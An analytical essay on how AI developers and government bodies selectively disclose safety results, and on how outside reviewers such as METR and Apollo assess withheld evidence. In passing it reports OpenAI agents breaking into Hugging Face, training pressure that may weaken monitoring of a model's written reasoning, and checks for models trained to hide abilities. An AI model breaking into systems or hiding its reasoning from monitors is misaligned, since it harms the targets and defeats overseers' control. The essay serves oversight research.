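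Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change a firm's share price without changing its earnings. He argued that investors can't tell whether a manager has any information, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news. Similarly, if some organizations have results they are not free to publish, an organization that withholds bad results by choice can pass for one of them.

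Let the quality of developers' results be spread evenly from 0 to 1, and let a share q of developers be unable to publish whatever they found. The others publish only if their result looks better than silence would. Call the cutoff t. Silent developers are then a mixture. Those who can't publish make up q of the total and have an average quality of ½. Those who are hiding a result below t make up (1 − q) × t of the total and have an average quality of t/2. Readers who understand this will judge every silent developer by the average of the mixture:

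[q × ½ + (1 − q) × t × t/2] ÷ [q + (1 − q) × t]

A developer exactly at the cutoff looks equally good either way, so this average must equal t. Rearranging gives (1 − q)t² + 2qt − q = 0, and the solution is:

t = √q ÷ (1 + √q)

If q is 0.25, t is one-third. Of 100 developers, 25 can't publish, 75 can, and the worst 25 of those 75 stay silent. Readers assign all 50 silent developers a value of one-third. That is too high for the 25 who chose to stay silent, whose true average is one-sixth, and too low for the 25 who couldn't publish, whose true average is one-half.

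| Share unable to publish (q) | Free developers hide results below | Share of all developers who are silent | Share of silent developers who are hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 4% | 0.17 | 20% | 80% |
| 25% | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |

A little legitimate secrecy can therefore make it easy for many other developers to withhold results because it suits them. When only 1% of developers are unable to publish, nine out of ten silent developers are withholding results they could publish. Reducing legitimate secrecy also helps less than hoped, since cutting q from 25% to 4% only halves the cutoff.

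The model assumes that readers know q and draw the right conclusion from silence, but many real readers will not notice that a result is missing. If readers assumed that every silent developer was average, all developers with below-average results who were free to disclose them would stay silent.

One way to lower q is to make fewer results unpublishable, by giving restrictions an end date or by releasing a range where an exact score would be dangerous. The other is to help readers distinguish developers who can't publish from those who choose not to. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* found that the cutoff below which firms withhold information falls as investors become more likely to know whether a firm has received any. An AI developer could publish its list of planned tests, so that it can't later pretend it never ran one of them. An outside party could also confirm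 that a restriction was in place before anyone saw the result. Developers with decent results that they truly can't publish should welcome this, because readers are assuming those results are worse than they are. Vague claims of "security reasons" and contracts that forbid all publication raise q, because they let developers withhold more results without looking suspicious.

### Secrecy that depends on the result

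The publishing ban in the worked case applies equally to good and bad results, whereas the ban under the Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers for biological tests applies mainly to alarming ones.

Suppose a developer scores four models a year on a dangerous ability and withholds any score above 50. In the first year the scores are 10, 20, 30 and 40, and it publishes all of them. In the second year they are 30, 40, 60 and 70, and it publishes only the 30 and the 40. The true average doubles from 25 to 50, but the published average rises only from 25 to 35. If every score is above 50 in the third year, the developer will publish nothing, and the most recent public scores will still be the reassuring ones from the second year.

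A reader who knows how often a developer withholds alarming and reassuring results can learn something from a missing one. Suppose 10% of results are alarming, and the developer withholds 90% of those but only 5% of the reassuring ones. The chance that a missing result was alarming is then 67%, up from 10% for results overall. An attacker can make the same calculation, so the secrecy has mostly failed. If the developer routinely withheld half of its reassuring results instead of 5%, the chance would be only 17%. This would protect alarming results much better, but it would also make it easier for a developer to hide embarrassing ones.

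There are still serious reasons to decide whether to withhold a result based on what it shows. A successful attempt to get help with a pathogen shows an attacker which model to use and what to ask about, while a failed attempt is of little use. The Forum also warns of "attention hazards", meaning that a report can increase risk just by drawing attention to a way of misusing AI. It therefore advises against singling out models that are both good at producing harmful information and badly protected. Some groups may also want to hide which branch of biology a test covered, depending on the result.

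These are good reasons to withhold details, but much weaker reasons to withhold the overall level of risk. A developer could avoid the bias by deciding the level of detail for each subject before testing, for example by publishing every virology score as a range, whether good or bad. Outsiders would then have less evidence for checking reassuring claims.

### Selection inside a report

A developer that publishes something about every model can still choose which results to include, such as those with safeguards on or off. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research group FAR.AI, found that most companies reported only one of these two kinds of results.

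A survey of models up to early 2025 found that OpenAI had published results for its o1 model both with and without safeguards. Anthropic reported on versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that it called "low-refusal", without defining the term, and gave no results with safeguards on. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 gave only results with safeguards on. For Llama 3.1, Meta wrote one sentence, saying it had not detected a meaningful increase in what malicious users could do. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation of its R1 model. The survey does not show what these companies publish now.

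To show why both figures matter, Bowen and colleagues ran two tests of their own on four models. Because they could not access versions without safeguards, they measured knowledge with chemistry questions too mild to trigger a refusal. They then rewrote the questions as realistic requests from someone trying to make a chemical weapon and recorded how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct answers to chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
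|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 look the same on knowledge, while o1 and Gemini look the same on compliance. But a thief who stole o1 and removed its safeguards would have a more knowledgeable model than one who did the same with Gemini. The researchers marked models as concerning above 60% accuracy and 20% compliance, thresholds they acknowledged were arbitrary. With a 50% accuracy threshold, Claude would have joined the more capable group. The comparison demonstrates the method well, but it is weak as a safety ranking.

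Switching between tests with and without safeguards can also create the appearance of progress. Suppose a developer tests a model without safeguards and reports that it gives harmful answers to 60% of requests. The next year's model would give harmful answers to 75% in the same test, but the developer tests it with safeguards on and reports 8%. Both reported figures are accurate, but a chart joining them would show a large improvement even if the safeguards had not improved.

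A developer can also make a model look safer by reporting only some of the categories tested. If a developer compares two equally safe models on 20 kinds of harmful request, and each comparison has a 5% chance of showing a statistically significant improvement by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. The developer can then publicize that result alone without saying anything false. Real differences between categories, like the 30-fold gap in the UK AI Security Institute's jailbreaking times for one model, give developers even more room to choose favorable results.

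Choosing the measure after seeing the results can mislead in the same way. A developer might look at the number of flaws, the success rate of attacks, the average time to break and the longest time to break, and announce whichever improved. Decisions about how to clean the data can have the same effect. For example, after seeing employees' survey answers, Anthropic chose to question only those whose answers implied more risk. Such decisions are often innocent and sometimes correct. But readers cannot judge a figure properly without knowing what else the developer could have published, and they cannot find that out when the results are secret.

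### FBI searches of foreign-intelligence data

A series of figures can also mislead when its definition changes. US surveillance statistics are an unusually well-documented example, in which the searches are secret and only their number is public.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. These include messages exchanged with Americans, and the FBI can search the collected material for an American's name, phone number or email address. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) publishes a yearly count of these searches.

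The count originally included every search, even if agents looked up the same address many times. In its 2023 report, ODNI switched to counting each search term once, as other agencies did, and recalculated the figures for the two earlier years. ODNI (2023) said it would show the old and new figures side by side so that readers could compare years.

| Twelve months to November | Counting every search | Counting each term once |
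|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,324,057 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 3,394,053 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 204,090 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | – | 57,094 |
| 2024 | – | 5,518 |
| 2025 | – | 7,413 |

This was a good way to handle a change of method. Between 2020 and 2022, the number of searches fell by 85% on the old count and 86% on the new one. Comparing the old figure for 2020 with the new figure for 2022 would have given a fall of 91%.

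The recalculation also shows why a single year of overlap may not be enough. Repeated searches made up 36% of the old count in 2020, 13% in 2021 and 42% in 2022. If ODNI had published both the old and recalculated counts only for 2022, a reader who used that year's ratio to convert the 2021 total would have gotten about 2 million instead of the recalculated figure of nearly 3 million. The mix of searches was different in 2021 because the FBI ran about 1.9 million searches in one investigation to look for possible victims of foreign hackers targeting US infrastructure.

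That investigation also makes 2021 a bad starting point for measuring progress. It caused nearly all of that year's increase, so much of the following year's fall would have happened without any reform. The counting rules inflate the totals too. The FBI counts every search in a batch if any one of the terms concerns an American, so a batch of 50 with one American in it adds 50 to the total.

The choice of years still matters. An official fact sheet, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, advertises a 94% drop from 2022 to 2025. The arithmetic is right, and both years use the new method. But the 2025 figure was 34% higher than the 2024 figure, and ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) calls this increase slight. The report's summary also states that the counting method "does not change", although its FBI section, about 20 pages later, describes the switch.

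The count also depended, less visibly, on what the FBI treated as a search. According to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing from an advocacy group that wants tighter limits on the programme, Justice Department officials learned in August 2024 that FBI staff were using a "filtering" tool to find Americans' messages. The FBI did not count or audit these uses as searches. The centre concludes that the reported fall in searches in 2024 relies on incomplete data, and that nobody is likely to establish the true number.

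The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) gives a more sympathetic account, based on a staff report from a federal privacy board. The tool was a menu that let agents narrow search results to particular people. At first nobody regarded this as a separate search, but the Justice Department later decided that it was one, and the FBI now records it. The Brennan Center, citing press reports about a classified court ruling, replies that the FBI kept using a similar tool without following the rules. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, an opinion article, criticizes the continued secrecy of the ruling.

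Outsiders can't settle that dispute, but most of the fall is probably real. In April 2024, Congress began to require approval before each search of this kind, and several officials told the Justice Department's inspector general that they were worried about how few searches agents were running. The filtering tool does cast doubt on the size of the fall and on the FBI's claim that more than 99% of its searches follow the rules, because that percentage can't include searches that nobody recorded.

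An AI developer could mislead people without meaning to. If it counts successful jailbreaks only in its chat product, and users move to a new coding tool, the count will fall.

### District control in Afghanistan

Sometimes a data series stops altogether. From late 2015, the US public could follow the war in Afghanistan through estimates of who controlled each of the country's 407 districts. Resolute Support, the US-commanded NATO mission, made the estimates. SIGAR, the inspector general Congress created to audit US spending there, published them every quarter.

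The figures got steadily worse. KUOW's *The U.S. Public Will No Longer Have a Key Data Point* reports that the government's share of districts fell from 72% in November 2015 to 54% in October 2018. That was the last figure. In April 2019 SIGAR announced that the mission had stopped making the assessments because they were "of limited decision-making value" to its commander.

The commander had a point about the estimates' quality, since they came from the regional commands' own view of events on the ground. Marine Corps Times' *Classified or nonexistent* reports that in 2017 the mission described the assessments as "methodologically improved" when it made them more subjective, so the series already had a break. Assessors could also disagree widely. For late July 2018, the mission counted 226 districts under government control or influence, while Long War Journal's *Afghanistan watchdog* put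 only 145 under government control. Some of that gap may exist because the mission also counted districts under government influence.

But officers who grade their own regions have more reason to overrate security than to underrate it, so a decline in their figures is fairly credible. The mission also offered no replacement. SIGAR's key points, reproduced in Small Wars Journal's *Latest SIGAR Quarterly Report Now Online* (2019), described the series as the mission's only unclassified metric that had consistently tracked security on the ground. Marine Corps Times reported that senior officers had cited the data as an important measure of success. If the mission had found the measure useless, it would more likely have said so while the numbers were good.

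The mission told SIGAR that it had no other product with district-level figures for the command. If that was true, ending the assessments did more damage than classifying them would have, because a government can later declassify assessments only if someone made them at the time.

The timing alone doesn't prove that the mission wanted to hide bad news, and AI developers often have good reasons to retire a test, such as every new model passing it. They should still report the last score and run the old and new tests side by side at least once. Otherwise readers can't tell whether a developer dropped the test because it had become too easy or because the results were embarrassing.

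### When a published figure becomes a target

Publishing a figure can also change the work it measures. Goodhart's law is usually put as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Interaction between Information Acquisition, Operating Activities, and Voluntary Disclosure* (2007), an accounting paper, cites earlier work by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, which found that managers put too much effort into the tasks that most affect their measured performance. In the paper's own model, managers can also choose whether to release the measure, and having that choice leads them to run the firm less well.

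Suppose a safety team has 100 hours. Blocking one wording of a jailbreak takes an hour and removes 1 unit of risk. Repairing the weakness behind a family of jailbreaks takes 50 hours and removes 80 units. A team that wants to reduce risk will repair two weaknesses and remove 160 units. If its manager has promised the public a large number of "flaws fixed", the team will block 100 wordings and remove 100 units. The team will report 50 times as many fixes as if it had made the two repairs, but the model will be less safe.

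The testing changes as well. If the company rewards testers for each flaw, they will look for flaws that are quick to find and report ten variations of one flaw separately. If a high number embarrasses the company, it may hire fewer testers or give them less time.

Hours to break can mislead in less obvious ways. If the model replies more slowly, each attempt takes longer and the hours rise, even though the attacker needs no more skill. A developer might also raise the hours by no longer hiring the firm that broke its last model in 20 minutes. Neither change requires falsifying results, and an outsider who saw only the hours would miss both. Publishing the number of attempts would expose the slow replies, and keeping some of the same testers from year to year would make it harder to choose weaker ones.

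The FBI's experience suggests how a target can harm the work it was supposed to improve. From 2023 the bureau set escalating penalties for staff who repeatedly broke the search rules through negligence. It also began to assess the heads of its field offices on how they managed compliance, as one of several measures that could affect their promotions and bonuses. Compliance improved, but in the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), several witnesses suggested that fear of discipline was one reason the number of searches fell. Some described "audit fatigue" that made staff unwilling to search at all, and witnesses worried that the FBI might miss a threat as a result. The inspector general did not investigate the causes of the decline, so this explanation is only the opinion of people who worked there. It is plausible,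 though, because staff can avoid improper searches by not searching. Similarly, an AI company that punished staff for every flaw found in their work could expect them to stop looking for flaws.

Several simple commitments would prevent many of the distortions in this section, although each leaves a gap.

| Commitment | Distortion it addresses | How a figure could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed definitions | A change in the counting rule that looks like a change in safety | Activity moves outside the definition, as it did with the FBI's filtering tool |
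| Choosing the metric, categories and comparison year before testing | Picking whichever result looks best | The developer chooses a metric that it already expects to improve |
| Overlap years, with old and new methods side by side | A break when a definition has to change | One year's ratio between the methods may not fit other years |
| Fixed publication dates | Delaying or dropping bad results | The report appears on time with very little in it |

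Fixed dates also help with Dye's problem. If a report is due every March and none appears, readers know something is missing. SIGAR had to report every quarter and explain the gap, which is how the public learned that the Afghan assessments had ended.

None of these commitments solves Goodhart's problem, and choosing the metric in advance can make it worse, because the developer then knows exactly which number to improve. Having someone else keep a second measure that the safety team can't see partly addresses this. If the published number of repairs doubles while a set of private attacks works as well as before, the team has been optimizing the number rather than safety. The developer can keep the attacks private and publish only whether the two measures moved together. This works only as long as the team doesn't find out what is in the second test, so whoever runs it will have to replace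 the attacks periodically, overlapping the old and new sets each time.

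## Outside reviewers who see the withheld evidence

An outside reviewer can read what a developer has cut from its public report and say publicly whether it matters. The value of this judgment depends on what the developer showed the reviewer, what the reviewer could ask, and who could stop the reviewer from publishing. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are a good example because METR described its procedure in an appendix to each review.

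### What the reviewer receives and may ask

Anthropic's pilot report of October 2025 covered the *sabotage risk* of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which is the risk that a model acting on its own does something that contributes to a later catastrophe. Bowman and colleagues released it with two reviews, one by an internal Anthropic team and one by METR.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft of the risk report on 20 August, with the planned deletions and their replacement text marked. It also shared the internal team's critique, sample data from its tests of the models' behaviour, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 had not crossed a capability threshold for autonomy.

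METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm or deny. These included that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability, and that METR's access let it get about as much out of the model as Anthropic's own staff could. Anthropic's answers are secret, but METR published the questions, so readers know what METR thought its conclusions depended on.

At least one of Anthropic's answers turned out to be doubtful. Claude models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can monitor that text for signs of bad intent. Monitoring works less well if training has rewarded the model for reasoning that looks innocent. Anthropic first said that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It then revised parts of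 its report, a correction that no reader of the public version could have prompted.

METR had to take other answers on trust. To test the checklist, it asked to interview employees who had not seen their employer's responses. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By publication, METR had interviewed one person and noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but a single interview was unlikely to reveal any.

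### Four tests for a redaction

Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions, using four criteria.

| Criterion | Question | METR's answer in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What did the developer remove, and how much? | Fairly small passages about how Anthropic filters data and trains models, how its models differ across generations, and the state of its internal research |
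| Justification | Do the stated reasons apply to the missing material? | Yes, it was either useful for misuse or commercially sensitive |
| Balance | Do the developer's legitimate interests justify the loss to the public? | Yes, since publishing it would have added little to transparency or safety, or done harm |
| Materiality | Does the missing material affect the reviewer's view of the report's claims? | In two places only |

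Both material redactions concerned how the models compared with earlier ones. Anthropic withheld its estimate of how much more *effective compute* it had used to train Opus 4. Effective compute is the computing power needed to reach a given performance with a fixed set of algorithms. The estimate helped rule out a dramatic jump in ability over an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic also withheld some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. These details helped show that the report's conclusions applied to Opus 4.1. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise this material. The final report mentions that Anthropic shared it with METR, and METR considered the redactions appropriate.

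Materiality is the most useful of the four criteria because it shows readers which parts of the argument they cannot check for themselves. In this case, it also shows that METR relied on Anthropic for the effective compute estimates, which METR could not directly verify, even though this was one of the two points where readers depended most on METR.

METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every deletion where it occurred. This confirmation takes little effort to give and is useful because it means that unmarked passages are complete.

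### Who approves publication

Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication because the two organisations had a nondisclosure agreement. They understood informally that Anthropic would check for confidential information, not approve the conclusions. Anthropic asked for no changes, and METR reported that the review had not affected its conclusions or tone.

Exchanges before that stage had already changed the review. An earlier version listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final one lists 9 minor and 3 significant. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems in its report, which is good, but readers of the final review cannot tell how many errors Anthropic made before an outsider pointed them out.

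In 2026, METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2026) covers the version METR first received, on 11 February, and a companion review covers a draft of 3 March. METR advised readers to use the first review. It had seen the five passages that Anthropic cut from the public version, and Anthropic had answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it judged several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis. It had also noticed some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. METR's confidence rested partly on the fact that the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

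METR's review of May 2026 covered the section on automated research, which contained the flawed staff survey. METR accepted the section's conclusion but found the published evidence inadequate. According to METR, Anthropic could require redactions of sensitive information or veto the review altogether. It did neither. METR wants future agreements to let the developer require redactions but not veto a review.

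"No redactions" can be less reassuring than it sounds. METR was describing its own review, from which Anthropic removed nothing. The section under review also had no marked deletions, because Anthropic had written it with summaries of internal tests, monitoring and survey answers instead of the evidence. METR had seen some of that evidence but did not assess whether leaving it out was appropriate. The four criteria therefore never apply to a developer that summarises from the start, however much it leaves out.

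A reviewer can still compare such a summary with the private version. METR's *Updates* lists reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 report, published in October and November. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the commentator Brinsa (2026) describes METR's findings on the section about automated research. In its public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the confidential version, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up research by a factor of just under two. It considered this central estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. If Brinsa's account is right, the public wording was accurate about the central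 estimate but hid how close it was to two.

### What a veto does to a favourable review

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the withheld evidence contains a serious problem. A reviewer would find such a problem 70% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the reviewer reports no problem, readers should lower their estimate to about 7%:

(0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) ≈ 0.07

A veto alone does not change this figure, because a developer has no reason to block a favourable review, so the same favourable reviews appear with or without one. A veto makes a favourable review less informative if reviewers soften their findings to avoid being blocked. If reviewers turned half of their critical reviews into favourable ones for fear of a veto, they would report only 35% of problems, and a favourable review would lower the estimate only to 14%.

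A developer that can block a review and conceal that it took place could also suppress critical reviews without being questioned. Anthropic partly guarded against this in the May review by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report. If no review had appeared, people would have asked why.

### Four companies in one report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* removed the veto but allowed companies to leave without anyone knowing. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) had set out the plan, which was to assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company periodically and combine the results into a public report on the industry. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that this is much more promising for such risks than reviewing one model at the moment of its release. The first exercise ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026, with Anthropic, Google,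 Meta and OpenAI taking part, and METR published the result in May. METR describes the process:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. It also supplied non-public information on what the models could do, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its research was moving.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
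3. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and could have them removed or made anonymous.
4. METR wrote the public report. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

No company had the right to approve the public report, so none could block a conclusion. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit certain reports for approval. Companies could still withhold the facts that supported a conclusion, and readers would then have only METR's word for it.

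METR put a *redaction summary statement* at the top of the report, assuring readers that the companies had redacted nothing important beyond what the report noted. METR acknowledged that importance was a subjective judgement. It mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some interesting supporting details were redacted without any note. This is a weaker assurance than readers had in October 2025, when Anthropic marked each deletion in place.

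Materiality also depends on what the reader wants to know. METR was drawing conclusions about the industry and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. If one of the four had much worse security than the others, that might not change a conclusion about the industry, so METR could honestly treat the company's name as immaterial. But to a customer or regulator of that company, the name would be the most important fact in the report. Reviewers could reduce this problem by listing the questions they had in mind when they judged what was material.

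METR disclosed that it also sometimes dropped unflattering claims that it could not firmly support and that mattered little to its main assessment. Leaving out such claims is ordinary editing, and it would bias the report only if METR kept flattering claims that were just as weak. Outsiders cannot check whether it did. METR also said that its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this affected the design of the pilot and how readily METR objected to redactions.

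It replies to these concerns that it stands by its conclusions, that no template for such an exercise existed, and that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. It also wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public. That defence is reasonable for a first attempt, but it would be less persuasive if later rounds kept the same terms.

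### The silent exit

Any company could withdraw, for any reason, until it approved the use of its non-public information, and METR would not have reported the withdrawal. Since the private reports came first, a company could read METR's findings about itself and then withdraw.

If ten companies begin separate reviews on these terms, and three of the four that are heading for unfavourable reviews withdraw, readers will see seven reviews, one of them unfavourable. Even if all seven are accurate, readers would conclude that about 14% of companies have a problem, when the true share is 40%.

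If the evaluator disclosed that ten companies had started, readers could work out how wrong the published share might be. The three missing reviews might all have been favourable or all unfavourable, so between one and four of the ten companies have a problem. The evaluator would not have to name anyone, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, so people would probably guess which had left.

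METR named the four companies that finished the exercise. xAI is not among them, and readers can't tell whether it declined, withdrew or was never invited. If METR found something alarming at the four companies, that finding would stand even if others had left. Reassuring findings are easier to doubt, because a company with worse practices had more reason to leave.

The option to leave silently may also influence reviews of the companies that stay, because an evaluator that could lose a participant at any moment has a reason to accept a doubtful redaction. METR listed the silent exit among the choices it made for the sake of its relationships with the companies, and some companies might have refused to join without it. One compromise would be to allow silent withdrawal only until a company receives its private report. Companies could still try the process, but any that left after reading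 the findings would have to do so publicly. METR could test this in the similar exercise it tentatively planned for late 2026.

### Choosing, paying and equipping the reviewer

Developers mostly choose their own reviewers, so a developer that dislikes one review can ask someone else to do the next. Someone other than management could choose the reviewer. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, was authorised to request an external review of the August report. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the Trust had not done so, and he thought it should at least do so next time.

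METR depends on AI companies for access more than for money. *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no payment for this work, although companies provide access to their models and free use of them. In August 2026 METR reported about $71 million in funding commitments over the previous six months. But a company that dislikes a review can decline the next one, and METR has no right to insist.

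Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work and that the two have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is probably too large to need Anthropic's money, but it has an obvious reason to keep a business partner happy.

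A reviewer with good access may also lack the time to use it. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days on site in total. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had much worse judgement than human researchers. Other reviewers should also disclose when they do this, because otherwise readers will assume that a person read the evidence.

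### Embedded evaluators

Most of these reviews began with a document that the developer had written. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company with access like that of employees, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise. On 29 September both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with four others. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the accord is voluntary and encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". It remained undecided who would pay the evaluators, what they would see and whom they would report to.

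Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive the people who run them, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some serious risks come from models that a company uses internally long before release, and many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model.

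Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. It explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it would let evaluators see the safety information it could not publish, and have them share their evidence and reasoned conclusions. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, gives the terms. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

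Customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture are off limits to the evaluators. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries about leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors. It adds that Anthropic generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when they really matter. METR's team keeps its work separate even from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

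OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented the programme as supporting its commitments under the accord. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and will have the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of their work.

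The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's publication terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Under these terms, Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

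| Arrangement | Developer's control over publication | What the evaluator may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic, October 2025 | Review of the text, informally limited to confidential information | Its conclusions, and a judgement of the redactions |
| METR's review of Anthropic, May 2026 | Redactions and a general veto | Its conclusions if Anthropic did not veto them, and whether Anthropic had redacted anything |
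| *Frontier Risk Report*, May 2026 | Approval of non-public facts, and a silent exit | Its conclusions without approval, and a summary statement about redactions |
| Anthropic's first tier (SecureBio) | Approval required | Findings of a narrow investigation, once approved |
| Anthropic's second tier | Redactions only | Findings without approval, and objections to redactions |
| Anthropic's third tier (METR) | Redactions in narrow categories | Much the same as in the second tier, but based on employee-like access |
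| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Redactions, and confirmation of what employees say | Two reports, with the effect of redactions and any refusals to confirm |

The terms that METR and Apollo now have are a clear improvement on a general veto. A right to object publicly to redactions makes unreasonable ones embarrassing for the developer without revealing its secrets. That right is less useful when reviewers don't know the material exists, so the limits on access matter as much as the right to publish.

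Most criticism of OpenAI's programme is about access. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo by citing technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Transluce has access only to the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model earns rewards for good results) and can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of them.

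Contact with employees is the most contentious restriction. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story, reports that if an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said employees help evaluators find their blind spots. She also objected that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

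Employees may be reluctant to talk anyway. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but one of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. The October 2025 review of Anthropic had a better arrangement in principle, since METR could contact employees privately, but it conducted only one interview before publication.

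### Grading the assurance

Anthropic's tiers grade evaluators by what they can see and publish. Readers also need to know how thoroughly the evaluator checked each claim, which can vary within a single report. Financial auditors already distinguish two levels of assurance. For *limited assurance*, they do a modest amount of checking and report that they noticed nothing to suggest the accounts were wrong. For *reasonable assurance*, they test the underlying records in more depth and give a positive opinion that the accounts are right.

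AI evaluators could adopt a similar scale, based on what they did to check a claim:

| What the evaluator did | What its statement can support |
|---|---|
| Read documents that the developer selected | The public summary matches those documents |
| Asked its own questions and received answers | The developer has committed itself to specific claims, which later evidence could contradict |
| Interviewed employees privately and inspected records of its own choosing | The developer's answers agree with evidence that the developer did not select |
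| Tested the withheld models itself | The result is correct, within the limits of the test |

On this scale, most of the private evidence in METR's October 2025 review belongs in the first two rows, and one interview belongs in the third. The *Frontier Risk Report* reaches the fourth row on model capabilities, because METR tested the models itself, but much of what it reports about the companies' internal practices relies on information the companies supplied. An overall grade would hide that difference, so evaluators should grade each major claim separately.

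The scale leaves out whether the evaluator can keep coming back. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank cannot dismiss its examiners, whereas an AI developer that is not legally required to undergo audits can decline to renew the arrangement.

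## Proving a result without revealing it

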